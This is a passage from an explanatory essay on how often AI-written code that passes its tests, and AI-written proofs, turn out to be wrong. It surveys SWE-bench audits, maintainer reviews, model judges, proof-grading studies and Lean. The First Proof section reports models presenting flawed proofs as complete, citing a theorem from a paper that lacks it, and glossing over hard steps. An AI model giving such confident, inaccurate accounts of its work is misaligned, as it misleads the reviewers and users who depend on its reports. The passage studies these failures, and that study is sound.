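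A video can pass such a test without being physically correct. The arm in *Dream.exe* copies only the gripper's movements, and the simulator computes what happens to the objects. If a generated mug melts into the table after the gripper lets go, the simulated mug will stay solid and the attempt can still succeed. A failure is ambiguous too, because the software may have estimated the depth of a good movement incorrectly. All three projects ran their tests in simulators, which only approximate real contact and friction.

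A planner may not need accurate predictions if they rank its options correctly. Suppose everything in a world model falls at half the normal rate. The model could still predict correctly that a hard push will knock a cup off a shelf and a gentle one won't, so a robot trying to keep the cup on the shelf would choose the gentle push. The robot might fail only if it had to catch the cup.

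## How often is code that passes its tests still wrong, and do reviewers notice?

Programs are easier to check than videos because anyone can run them. Most evaluations of generated code rely on test suites, which can catch errors only on the inputs someone chose.

Suppose the median program from the earlier example sorts the list of n entries and returns the entry at position n/2, rounded down and counting from zero.

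| Input | Function returns | Correct median |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 |
| [5] | 5 | 5 |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 3 | 2.5 |
| [4, 7, 7, 9] | 7 | 7 |

The function passes a suite with only the first two inputs. Adding a list of even length usually exposes the error, but not if the two middle entries are equal, as in the last row. Programmers often measure a suite's thoroughness by the share of lines of code it runs. Here the first test alone runs every line, because the error is a case the author forgot to write.

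A test suite is also a kind of surface, because it shows how a program behaves on only a few inputs, and many different programs behave identically on those inputs. If a program fails on a share q of all inputs, n tests chosen at random will all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Ten tests will almost always catch a program that fails on half of all inputs, but if it fails on only one input in 1,000, even 100 tests will miss the fault about 90% of the time. A skilled tester does better by choosing unusual inputs, but a programmer who forgot about even-length lists when writing the function will probably forget them again when writing the tests.

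Some test suites check almost nothing. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) vetted the tests in CoderEval, a set of programming problems, before using it to study judge models. For 26 of the 210 Java problems with a working reference solution, the tests accepted a function that did nothing or only returned a default value such as zero.

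### What stricter tests find

In 2023, the EvalPlus project wrote stricter tests for HumanEval, a popular set of short Python problems, and found that many programs that had passed the original tests were wrong.

Researchers have since done the same for SWE-bench Verified, which uses 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given a project's code and the text of an issue, and writes a patch (a set of edits to the code). The patch counts as working if it passes the project's tests. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 93 software developers screened the tasks, with three checking each one. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" despite this screening.

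*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes SWE-ABS, a stricter set of tests derived from each issue's official fix. SWE-ABS rejects 19.78% of the passing patches from the 30 best agents.

That figure is the share of accepted patches that are wrong, not the share of wrong patches that the tests accept, which is their false acceptance rate. Suppose an agent passes the original tests on 60 of 100 tasks, 19% of those patches are wrong, and every rejected patch is also wrong. The tests have accepted about 11 wrong patches and rejected 40, so their false acceptance rate is 22%. If a better agent passes 90 tasks with the same 19% wrong, the rate is 63%. It rises even though the tests are no weaker, because most of the better agent's errors are ones they can't detect.

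SWE-ABS probably rejects some correct patches, though. Its tests come from the official fix, so they can require details that aren't in the issue, such as the wording of an error message. Shen and colleagues examined 90 passing patches for Django, a web framework. SWE-ABS had rejected 60 and accepted 30.

| SWE-ABS verdict | What the re-examination found | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | The issue requires the behaviour that the failing test checks | 6 |
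| Rejected | Unclear whether the issue requires it | 14 |
| Rejected | The issue does not require it, but the patch still counts as wrong | 32 |
| Rejected | The patch is correct | 8 |
| Accepted | The patch is correct | 27 |
| Accepted | The patch fails on an input that the official fix handles | 3 |

SWE-ABS rejects 16.7% of all passing Django patches. If this small sample is representative, only about 2% of passing patches clearly break a requirement in the issue, or 6% counting the unclear cases. But if a patch must do everything the official fix does, over 20% are wrong, including those that SWE-ABS missed. How often passing code is wrong thus depends mostly on the standard used. A Claude model judged what each issue requires, and no person has repeated those judgments.

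### Would the maintainers accept it?

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three of the SWE-bench Verified projects. Maintainers are the developers who look after a project's code and decide which changes go into it. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or asked for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

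The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written patches, which the projects had already merged into their code, and accepted only 68%. Reviewers differ and are sometimes inconsistent, so METR treats 68% as the practical maximum and divides every acceptance rate by it. A 34% acceptance rate, for example, becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points before it.

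METR's error bars understate the uncertainty in the adjustment because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 patches, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. METR's two gaps imply that, on average, a little under 60% of the models' patches passed the tests and the maintainers accepted a little under a quarter. The adjusted gap could therefore be anywhere from 15 to 30 points, and even at the low end the tests were much more lenient than the maintainers.

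Not all of the patches in the gap were wrong. The maintainers rejected each patch mainly because it didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A verbose patch that works has no structural error. The mix of reasons also differed between models. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted hardly more often than those of its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of them passed the tests and failed only on quality.

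Another of METR's results suggests that most of the gap is not due to fussy maintainers. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable. When METR counted every patch that was at least 80% of the way there, the models' scores were still only about half as high as on the tests. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, and a working patch that only needed tidying would presumably have met it too.

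The agents in METR's study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do much better. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't revise its patch after feedback, whereas human developers usually can. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems and doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what the agents can do. The maintainers also worked without the project's usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human patches.

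### Tests that reject correct code

Test suites also reject correct code, though the evidence on how often seems contradictory at first. METR's maintainers looked at 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the SWE-bench Verified tests, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. Yet the OpenAI audit described earlier found unfair tests in at least 59.4% of the tasks it examined from the same benchmark.

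The results probably differ because each group chose its cases differently. OpenAI looked at tasks that models often failed, which are more likely to be unfair. As models improve, they solve the fair tasks but keep failing the unfair ones, so flawed tests cause a growing share of the remaining failures.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a harder replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public set as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken. Separately, five software engineers examined each suspicious task. By their judgments, 249 were broken.

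Most of the faults, including task descriptions that pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour, would make the tests reject good work. The engineers named weak tests, which accept incomplete work, as the most common fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. That may be an underestimate, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which don't include wrong patches that pass the tests.

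The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks. If about 30% are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of these passes. In other cases, the model must have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original fix from its training data. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

### Grading on mergeability

If tests are too narrow and maintainers' opinions vary, benchmark designers can ask maintainers to write down their standards in advance. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, took this approach with FrontierCode. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and listed the criteria for a good patch (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A patch that fails any "blocker" criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

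Several features of the grading address the faults in older benchmarks. If an agent writes its own tests, the grader runs them on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, because a test that passes both before and after the repair can't have detected the bug. A language model adapts the grader's tests to the names the agent chose, so that the grader doesn't reject a good patch over a function's name. Each task's author also tries to get a high score with a deliberately lazy solution, and checks that a valid but unusual solution passes.

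Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement on SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe it in one place as fewer wrong patches accepted and in another as fewer grading errors overall, including correct patches rejected. Cognition keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't easily check which description is right. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page on a later version, labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

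FrontierCode also rejects code that works. In one task, the agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly. The output was correct, but the patch failed a blocker. If a developer later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. No test of the program's current behaviour could detect this, and some maintainers would probably let it through.

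Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the current version, which has larger tasks and more criteria for thoroughness. These criteria cover things that an agent should work out for itself. For example, an issue might report a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a similar part nearby. A patch that fixes the bug only where it was reported looks complete and passes a test based on the report.

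At the launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The share of patches that a maintainer would merge should be higher than these scores, because a patch that clears every blocker still loses marks for minor faults.

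Code that human maintainers have merged can also be wrong. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, partly because checks found subtle faults in it. In one project, an AI agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

### Do human reviewers notice?

METR's maintainers found functional faults in patches that had passed the tests, so expert reviewers do notice some of them. We can't tell what share they missed, because there was no more reliable verdict to compare theirs with. The maintainers also had good reason to be thorough, since METR paid them by the hour and added a bonus if other reviewers rated their work highly.

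There is plenty of opinion about everyday code review. Agarwal and colleagues studied 3,100 articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026, and one difficulty they identify is "surface plausibility", meaning that AI-written code reads as clean and idiomatic. Developers they quote say this polish lowers a reviewer's guard. One complains that senior developers approve code that "looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". Others say they have learned to distrust AI-written code, often after seeing how much its quality varies, and that reading it with suspicion is slower but catches more.

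Agarwal and colleagues present this as a theory to test, not a finding. They used a language model to pick out the opinions, and people who publish them are more likely than most to be early enthusiasts or to have something to sell. The same documents also suggest a simpler explanation: AI has increased the amount of code to review. A developer with 200 changes to review will skim them whether they are polished or not. To separate the two effects, researchers could give reviewers the same bug in neat and untidy code, with the same time to find it.

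### Model reviewers and plausible but wrong patches

Many teams now have a second model review each patch before they merge it. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues tested how well this works, using their 90 Django patches. All 90 had passed the original tests, but by their corrected labels, 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Two of the three authors work at Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that includes this kind of review.

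Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. They could read the issue, run the code and write their own tests, but they couldn't see the official fix. They were told to reject a patch only if it missed a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted: low effort | Medium effort | High effort | J at low effort | J at high effort |
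|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 0.16 | 0.38 |

More effort helped every model, although the improvement for Sonnet narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance. Even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong patches. The models rarely rejected correct patches, and Opus rejected only 6% of them at every setting.

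In low-effort reviews, Opus accepted 18 patches without reasoning first, and six of them were wrong. Across the whole study, every review without reasoning ended in acceptance.

SWE-ABS implies that 16.7% of incoming patches for Django are wrong. At that rate, 83% are correct before review, and 91% of those that Opus accepts at high effort are correct. Moving Opus from low to high effort costs about 8 cents more per review, or roughly $2 for each extra wrong patch it stops. That seems cheap, provided the patches really are wrong.

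Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect that made it wrong and another 64 described part of it. These reviewers had the relevant evidence but didn't count it against the patch, like the judge that spotted the made-up principles in the toy-truck solution and still gave full marks.

But the reviewers may have been right to accept some of these patches, since their instructions were to overlook defects that didn't matter. Six of the patches clearly broke a requirement in the issue, and Opus at high effort accepted one of them. It accepted 17 of the 32 where the issue didn't require the tested behaviour. Six patches are too few for a reliable rate, but the contrast suggests that the 45% partly reflects disagreement about what the patch was supposed to do.

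The 27 rejections of correct patches also look more reasonable on inspection, because in 18 of them the reviewer had pointed out a real defect that the official fix shares. Claude models did this classification too, and no human checked it.

Opus's memory may have affected its verdicts. Given only the text of an issue, it reproduced every changed line of the official fix that didn't already appear in that text for 38 of 67 issues. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it remembered in full, compared with 31% for issues whose fix it remembered only in part. Opus may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, or the issues it remembered in full may be harder to review.

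### Does it matter who wrote the code?

Crupi and colleagues found that judge models overrate code written by models and underrate code written by people. They asked eight models, all from the GPT-4-turbo generation or earlier, whether Java and Python functions were correct, and compared the answers with test results. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones, which gives a Youden's J (the difference between the two rates) of 0.22.

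For each group of functions, the researchers subtracted the share that passed the tests from the share that the judge accepted. A positive difference means the judge was too generous. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, the difference ranged from +0.19 to +0.41 for Java functions written by models and was −0.47 for those written by people.

These numbers make the bias look larger than it is. All the human-written functions had passed their tests, so a judge could only underrate them. A judge that ignored the code and accepted 60% of functions at random would score −0.40 on human code that is all correct and +0.40 on model code of which 20% is correct, even though it treated both the same way.

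A fairer comparison uses only correct functions. GPT-4-turbo accepted 53% of those written by humans and 72% of all correct functions, so it must have accepted more than 72% of those written by models. The difference seems real, but it may come from the difficulty of the problems rather than a bias against human code. The human functions include solutions to the hardest problems, which the models mostly failed to solve, and correct solutions to hard problems may be harder to recognise. Having the same judge assess human and model solutions to the same problems would help settle this.

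The study also shows that seeded errors can make a model look better at judging code than it is. The researchers took Java functions that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted and made two new versions of each, one with a small bug and one with harmless changes, such as a renamed variable. GPT-4-turbo rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions and accepted 79% of the harmless ones, for a J of at least 0.67, three times its J on the unmodified functions written by people and models.

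### Files that no test can check

Test suites can't check the instruction files that many coding agents now follow. These files, such as AGENTS.md, contain instructions in ordinary English for working in a project, including which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. A mistake in one can affect everything the agent does in that project, and review is the only safeguard.

In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied 2,870 proposed changes to instruction files in popular public projects. For 71.9% of them, no reviewer made a substantive comment about the instructions. In a third of all the changes, reviewers commented on other parts, usually the code, but ignored the instruction file. The true share is probably higher than 71.9%, because the researchers excluded changes that nobody but the author had commented on.

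They then ran three AI reviewers, Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code, on 446 of the changes and counted how many of the human reviewers' 1,912 valid concerns each one raised. The best, OpenCode, raised 3.9% and the worst, Codex, raised 1.3%. None raised any of the 38 concerns about files, commands or practices that had never existed in the project. One instruction file mentioned a folder that didn't exist, and OpenCode listed that mention as one of the file's good points.

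The study's title overstates its findings. AI reviewers do far better on ordinary code, and Yang and colleagues cite benchmarks in which individual tools raised between 20% and 77% of the expected points. Scores on instruction files were low partly because the researchers used each product's standard review command and didn't try a prompt written for instruction files. About a third of Codex's reviews were brief dismissals that didn't address the instructions.

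The 3.9% figure also isn't comparable with the share of wrong patches that a reviewer catches. About a third of the human concerns were about something missing from the file, and others were about whether a rule was worth having, so an AI reviewer could make a different but equally valid point and get no credit. Even so, the AI reviewers found few of the plain errors. Although they could read the whole project, the best of them raised only 10 of the 199 concerns about incorrect facts.

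## How often do convincing written proofs fail, and who catches the errors?

Anyone can run a program, but somebody has to read a written proof, and one false sentence can undo pages of correct work. Here is a short proof that the square root of 4 is irrational, meaning that it isn't a fraction of two whole numbers:

> Suppose √4 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor above 1. Then a² = 4b², so 4 divides a², so 4 divides a. Write a = 4c. Then 16c² = 4b², which gives b² = 4c², so 4 also divides b. But a and b have no common factor, so this is impossible.

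The square root of 4 is 2, so the proof is wrong. The error is in the step "4 divides a², so 4 divides a", which fails when a is 2, because 4 divides 4 but not 2. The error is easy to miss because the same step is valid for every prime number. If a prime divides a × a, it must divide one of the two factors, and both are a. But 4 is 2 × 2, so each factor can supply one of the 2s. Replacing 4 with 2 throughout gives the standard, correct proof that √2 is irrational.

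With 8 in place of 4, the step is still invalid (8 divides 4² but not 4), but the conclusion is true, since √8 is irrational. A reader who checks only conclusions would reject the proof about √4 and accept the one about √8, although both contain the same mistake.

An invalid step is one that doesn't follow from what came before. A gap is a step that may well be true but that the proof doesn't justify. "2 divides a², so 2 divides a" is a harmless gap, because most readers can see that it holds because odd numbers have odd squares. Graders can reasonably disagree about gaps, since a step that is obvious to one reader may be the hard part of the proof for another. A proof can also assume its own conclusion. For example, a proof that a is even whenever a² is even might begin, "Since a² is even, write a = 2k", which already assumes that a is even.

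### Right answers from bad arguments

Many maths benchmarks check only the final answer, which software can do easily. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this misses faulty reasoning. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 test problems written by olympiad medallists, each with a short answer that needs a proof. A simple problem of this kind is to find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. A solver could try a = b = 1, which limits C to at most 2, then a = 1 and b = 4, which limits it to at most 2.5, and answer 2. That answer is correct, but the two examples don't prove that the inequality holds with C = 2 for all positive a and b.

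The researchers first asked a single judge model for an overall verdict on each solution, but it agreed poorly with human annotators on 80 solutions. They replaced it with one judge that checked the final answer and four that each looked for a particular fault.

| Fault | Solutions with the fault, average over models | Judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Missing justification | 85.0% | 96% |
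| Generalising from a few examples | 59.7% | 91% |
| Rounded numbers where exact ones are needed | 26.9% | 96% |
| Arithmetic mistakes | 6.8% | 71% |

Grok 3 mini gave the right answer to 71.5% of the problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed all five judges. For o1, the figures were 62.5% and 8.0%.

The judges' mistakes can't explain drops that large. Even if each of the four fault judges wrongly failed 10% of sound solutions, about two-thirds would still pass all four. But these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the reasoning models had to finish within 10,000 tokens (word fragments). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6% under that limit, mostly because it rarely reached a correct answer. In a later experiment on 40 of the problems, it scored 43%, probably because it had more tokens to work with.

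Human graders found a smaller gap between correct answers and valid proofs. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people check models' proofs for competition problems that the models had answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar scores for answers alone, but requiring a valid proof cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

### How reliable are the graders?

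The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six models, covering 1,010 problems, mostly from high-school competitions. The 13 graders had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked each proof as correct or incorrect and gave reasons, following guidelines on which omissions to tolerate. They could also abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain. Partway through, they began to receive a model's list of possible flaws in each proof, and they said it helped. The researchers found no sign that the list biased the graders towards the model's verdicts.

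The graders judged 57% of the proofs incorrect. That rate reflects the researchers' decision to use competitions on which they expected models to succeed about half the time. A more informative result is that only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 produced all but five of those.

About 10% of the proofs went to two graders, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs independently with probability p, then 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², and p is about 5%. The true error rate may be higher, because two graders who overlook the same subtle error will agree. Graders marked fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain, so they must have been confident in some of their wrong verdicts. Most disagreements arose because one grader had missed an error, which clearer guidelines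 can't fix.

Dekoninck and colleagues then tested judge models on 292 of the proofs. GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when it took a majority vote over five attempts. Two people agree about as often, so the best judges were roughly as good as a single trained grader on this task. Weaker models did much worse. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, less than the 64% it would have got by rejecting every proof. Three of the four models tested on their own proofs judged them less accurately than other models' proofs. For example, o3 judged only 77% of its own proofs correctly.

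### Reference solutions and marking schemes

A judge might do better with a correct solution to compare against. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave automated judges a correct solution to each problem in IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 attempts at olympiad-style problems that experts had graded from 0 to 7. The judges also had general grading instructions, but not the marking scheme, which lists the points for each part of a particular proof. A grade of 6 or 7 counts as a pass.

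Two cheap open models matched the experts' verdicts on 87.5% and 86% of a sample of 200 attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cost far more, matched them on 85.5% and 84%. These differences could easily be due to chance. Only the cheap models graded all 1,000 attempts, and the table shows acceptance rates calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Judge | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | J | Accepted proofs that are flawed |
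|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 95% | 28% | 0.68 | 36.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89% | 18% | 0.71 | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81% | 10% | 0.72 | 18.5% |
| Majority of the three | 91% | 16% | 0.75 | 25.6% |
| All three must accept | 78% | 7% | 0.71 | 14.5% |

The majority vote has the highest J, but requiring all three to accept is safer for someone who wants to avoid relying on a false theorem. Even then, about one in seven accepted proofs is flawed by the experts' standard.

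Awarding the right number of points is harder than deciding whether a proof passes. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, each chosen to lower the score by a certain number of points. Experts graded the resulting 48 solutions. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for identical grades and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

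Two experts scored 0.76 against each other, while the best model scored 0.53 when given only the problem and the attempted solution. Giving the models a reference solution and the marking scheme raised their scores by 0.06 on average, but all stayed below 0.70. Some small models did worse with the extra material, which they couldn't follow. Even with this material, Kimi K2.5 gave about two points too many on average on the 0–7 scale and Gemini 3 Pro about 1.4 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few.

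The low scores without help may not mean that the models missed the errors. A judge can find the faulty step and still not know whether the proof should lose one point or four. Dekoninck and colleagues found that official solutions made little difference when judges only had to mark a proof right or wrong. GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed, and the largest gain, for a small model, was 4.7 percentage points. Perhaps strong models can solve high-school problems themselves and so gain little from a reference. If so, the finding wouldn't carry over to problems that the judge can't solve.

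### University mathematics

Model judges were much more lenient with harder material. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours marking more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. The experts passed 67.7%. Of the proofs they failed, GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest of seven judge models, accepted 38.0%, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8%.

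DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate, 72.2%, was closest to the experts', partly because its errors cancelled out. It accepted 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the sound ones, which gives a J of 0.48. Calculated from the published rates, J is about 0.53 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 0.23 for Llama 4 Maverick.

They also imply that about 17% of the proofs GPT-5.2 Pro accepted were flawed. The share was similar, 14.5%, for the strictest rule on IMO-GradingBench, even though that rule accepted only 7% of flawed proofs. The shares are close because two-thirds of the QEDBench proofs were sound, compared with one-third on IMO-GradingBench.

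The judges' leniency varied by subject. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, two judges' average scores were about 0.15 too low, apparently because they penalised proofs for omitting routine steps that experts were happy to leave out. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max also tended to give higher scores to proofs with more LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas, but the correlations were weak, at about 0.16. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

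Gonzalez and colleagues argue that better instructions won't improve a model's marking much. When they told GPT-5.2 Pro to penalise proofs that used advanced theorems without deriving them, the correlation between its scores and the experts' went from 0.69 to 0.67. But the experts hadn't marked by that rule, so there was no reason to expect closer agreement. The result suggests that the model barely changed its marking, but it is weaker evidence that instructions can't improve it.

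### First Proof

A model may have seen the solutions to competition and textbook problems in training. First Proof avoids this by using problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. For the first batch, 11 mathematicians posted ten questions in February 2026 and kept their answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). In the organisers' own tests, the best public models struggled with many of the questions when given one attempt. The organisers didn't grade public submissions, so this batch gives no reliable failure rate.

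In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves on ten new problems and recruited 30 expert referees. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They judged that a solution with an error needed only minor revisions if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without their checking it again. Otherwise, it needed major revisions or could not be fixed. Referees could not rate a correct proof below "minor revisions" for bad writing or missing citations.

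| System | Flawless or minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, and timeouts corrupted parts of Momus's run. Of the 39 solutions, 22 (56%) failed. Some of these were openly incomplete, so the share that was both wrong and confident is lower.

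Others claimed success but had the same faults as the toy proofs above. On a problem about weighted coin tosses, the UCLA system relied on a lemma that the referees disproved with a counterexample. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro assumed its conclusion by quoting a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. In another solution, it explained the easy material at length, then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph about standard arguments.

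The organisers saw this last pattern repeatedly. Solutions explained routine steps in detail but were brief about the hardest ones, so the amount of detail was a poor guide to whether the argument held. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented its solution to a problem about random processes as a complete proof, but it cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning that exceptions can exist but have probability zero. The proof depended on those exceptions. According to the organisers, a non-expert would have struggled to isolate the error.

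Wrong proofs can also take up a lot of an expert's time. One ProofCouncil solution presented a claim as known, with two citations that didn't support it. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but concluded that finding one would take substantial work. Correct proofs can be tiring to check as well. A referee who rated one solution essentially flawless still found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

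Ten problems are too few to rank the systems precisely. The organisers scheduled a third batch, with a similar process, for August to October 2026.

### Models as referees of research proofs

In *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes the proof and another criticises it. The critic retains a record of earlier rounds, but a fresh copy without that record must also accept the proof before the system submits it. On one problem, the first critic accepted versions of an incomplete proof in seven rounds, and fresh critics rejected them all. Seeing several rounds of the work seems to have made the first critic less demanding, although this is only one case.

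Even the fresh critics made mistakes in both directions. One accepted the solution whose two citations did not support it, and the critics rejected every version of another proof that the human referees later passed. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 Pro the badly cited solution again, it partly identified the weak point but asked for only minor revisions. After it saw the human solution, it asked for major revisions.

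*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make proofs easier for a model to check. A model rewrites the proof as a series of small blocks. Each block states its assumptions and conclusion in ordinary mathematical language and gives an argument connecting them. The model then checks each block separately, taking the results of earlier blocks as given, and a final step determines which objections matter.

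One flawed olympiad solution establishes early on that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative. A later step treats this as meaning that all nonzero members of S have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement and not the second. In a long proof, a reader may remember the early result only roughly, so it can help that the block puts its exact wording next to the step that misuses it.

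To test the method on research mathematics, Barkallah and colleagues used 16 First Proof solutions on which the referees had agreed, 13 flawed and three correct. They combined the referees' reports into a list of 24 errors, each tied to a passage in the solution. GPT-5.5 looked for errors in each solution, either directly or with the block method. It got credit for an error only if it found the right passage and explained what was wrong. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each explanation matched a referee's.

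The block method found 66% of the errors and the direct method 54%. About three-quarters of each method's objections matched an error on the list. The difference is about three errors out of 24, which is weak evidence on its own. The block method also did better on a larger set of 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, but both methods still missed around 40% of the known errors after eight attempts.

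Objections that match nothing on the referees' list count as false alarms, but a few could be real errors the referees missed. The test included only three correct proofs, which is too few to estimate reliably how often the method would reject a correct one.

### Refereeing new theorems

AI systems now prove major theorems, so machine authorship is no longer a good reason for a referee to reject a proof. Even in the second First Proof batch, ProofCouncil solved the problem about random processes in a new way and proved a stronger intermediate result than the one in the human solution. As in the earlier example of the 1,000 proofs, a better generator makes accepted proofs more trustworthy unless its errors are also harder to catch.

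A new theorem usually comes without a reference solution, so results from judges that had one, such as those on IMO-GradingBench, may overstate how well the same judges would referee new work. GPT-5.5 Pro changed its assessment after it was given the human solution, which also suggests this.

A valid proof can also solve the wrong problem. Schmitt and colleagues ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from working mathematicians and received reviews of 21 results. Five were complete solutions, and two more looked promising. No reviewer reported an outright false proof of the stated problem, but two results were correct proofs of easier problems because the system had misread the original ones. An internal critic that misreads a problem the same way is unlikely to catch this error.

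Referees can save time by first comparing the theorem proved with the one requested, then looking up the cited results behind the hardest step. Asking what else the argument would prove can also help. For example, trying the proof that √2 is irrational with 4 in place of 2 shows that it relies on a fact about primes. If the proof is also available in a language such as Lean, a computer can check the steps. But as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research*, someone still has to decide whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

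## Does a machine-checked proof settle the matter?

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms, the rules of logic and results it has already checked. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists theorems with machine-checked proofs, ranging from the four-colour theorem to Fermat's Last Theorem.

Much of the software in a proof assistant like Lean helps people and AI systems find proofs. This software can contain bugs, but it has to produce a fully detailed proof, and a much smaller program called the kernel checks each step. A bug in the search software therefore usually leads to a rejected proof rather than an accepted false theorem.

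The flawed proof that √4 is irrational shows how the kernel catches errors. The bad step goes from "4 divides a²" to "4 divides a". Lean's library has this rule for primes, so using it here requires a proof that 4 is prime. No such proof exists, so the kernel rejects the step, however natural it sounds.

The kernel verifies a proof of the formal statement exactly as written. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces the path from a problem in ordinary language to a reported result and finds that errors can enter at every stage.

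| Stage | How an error can enter |
|---|---|
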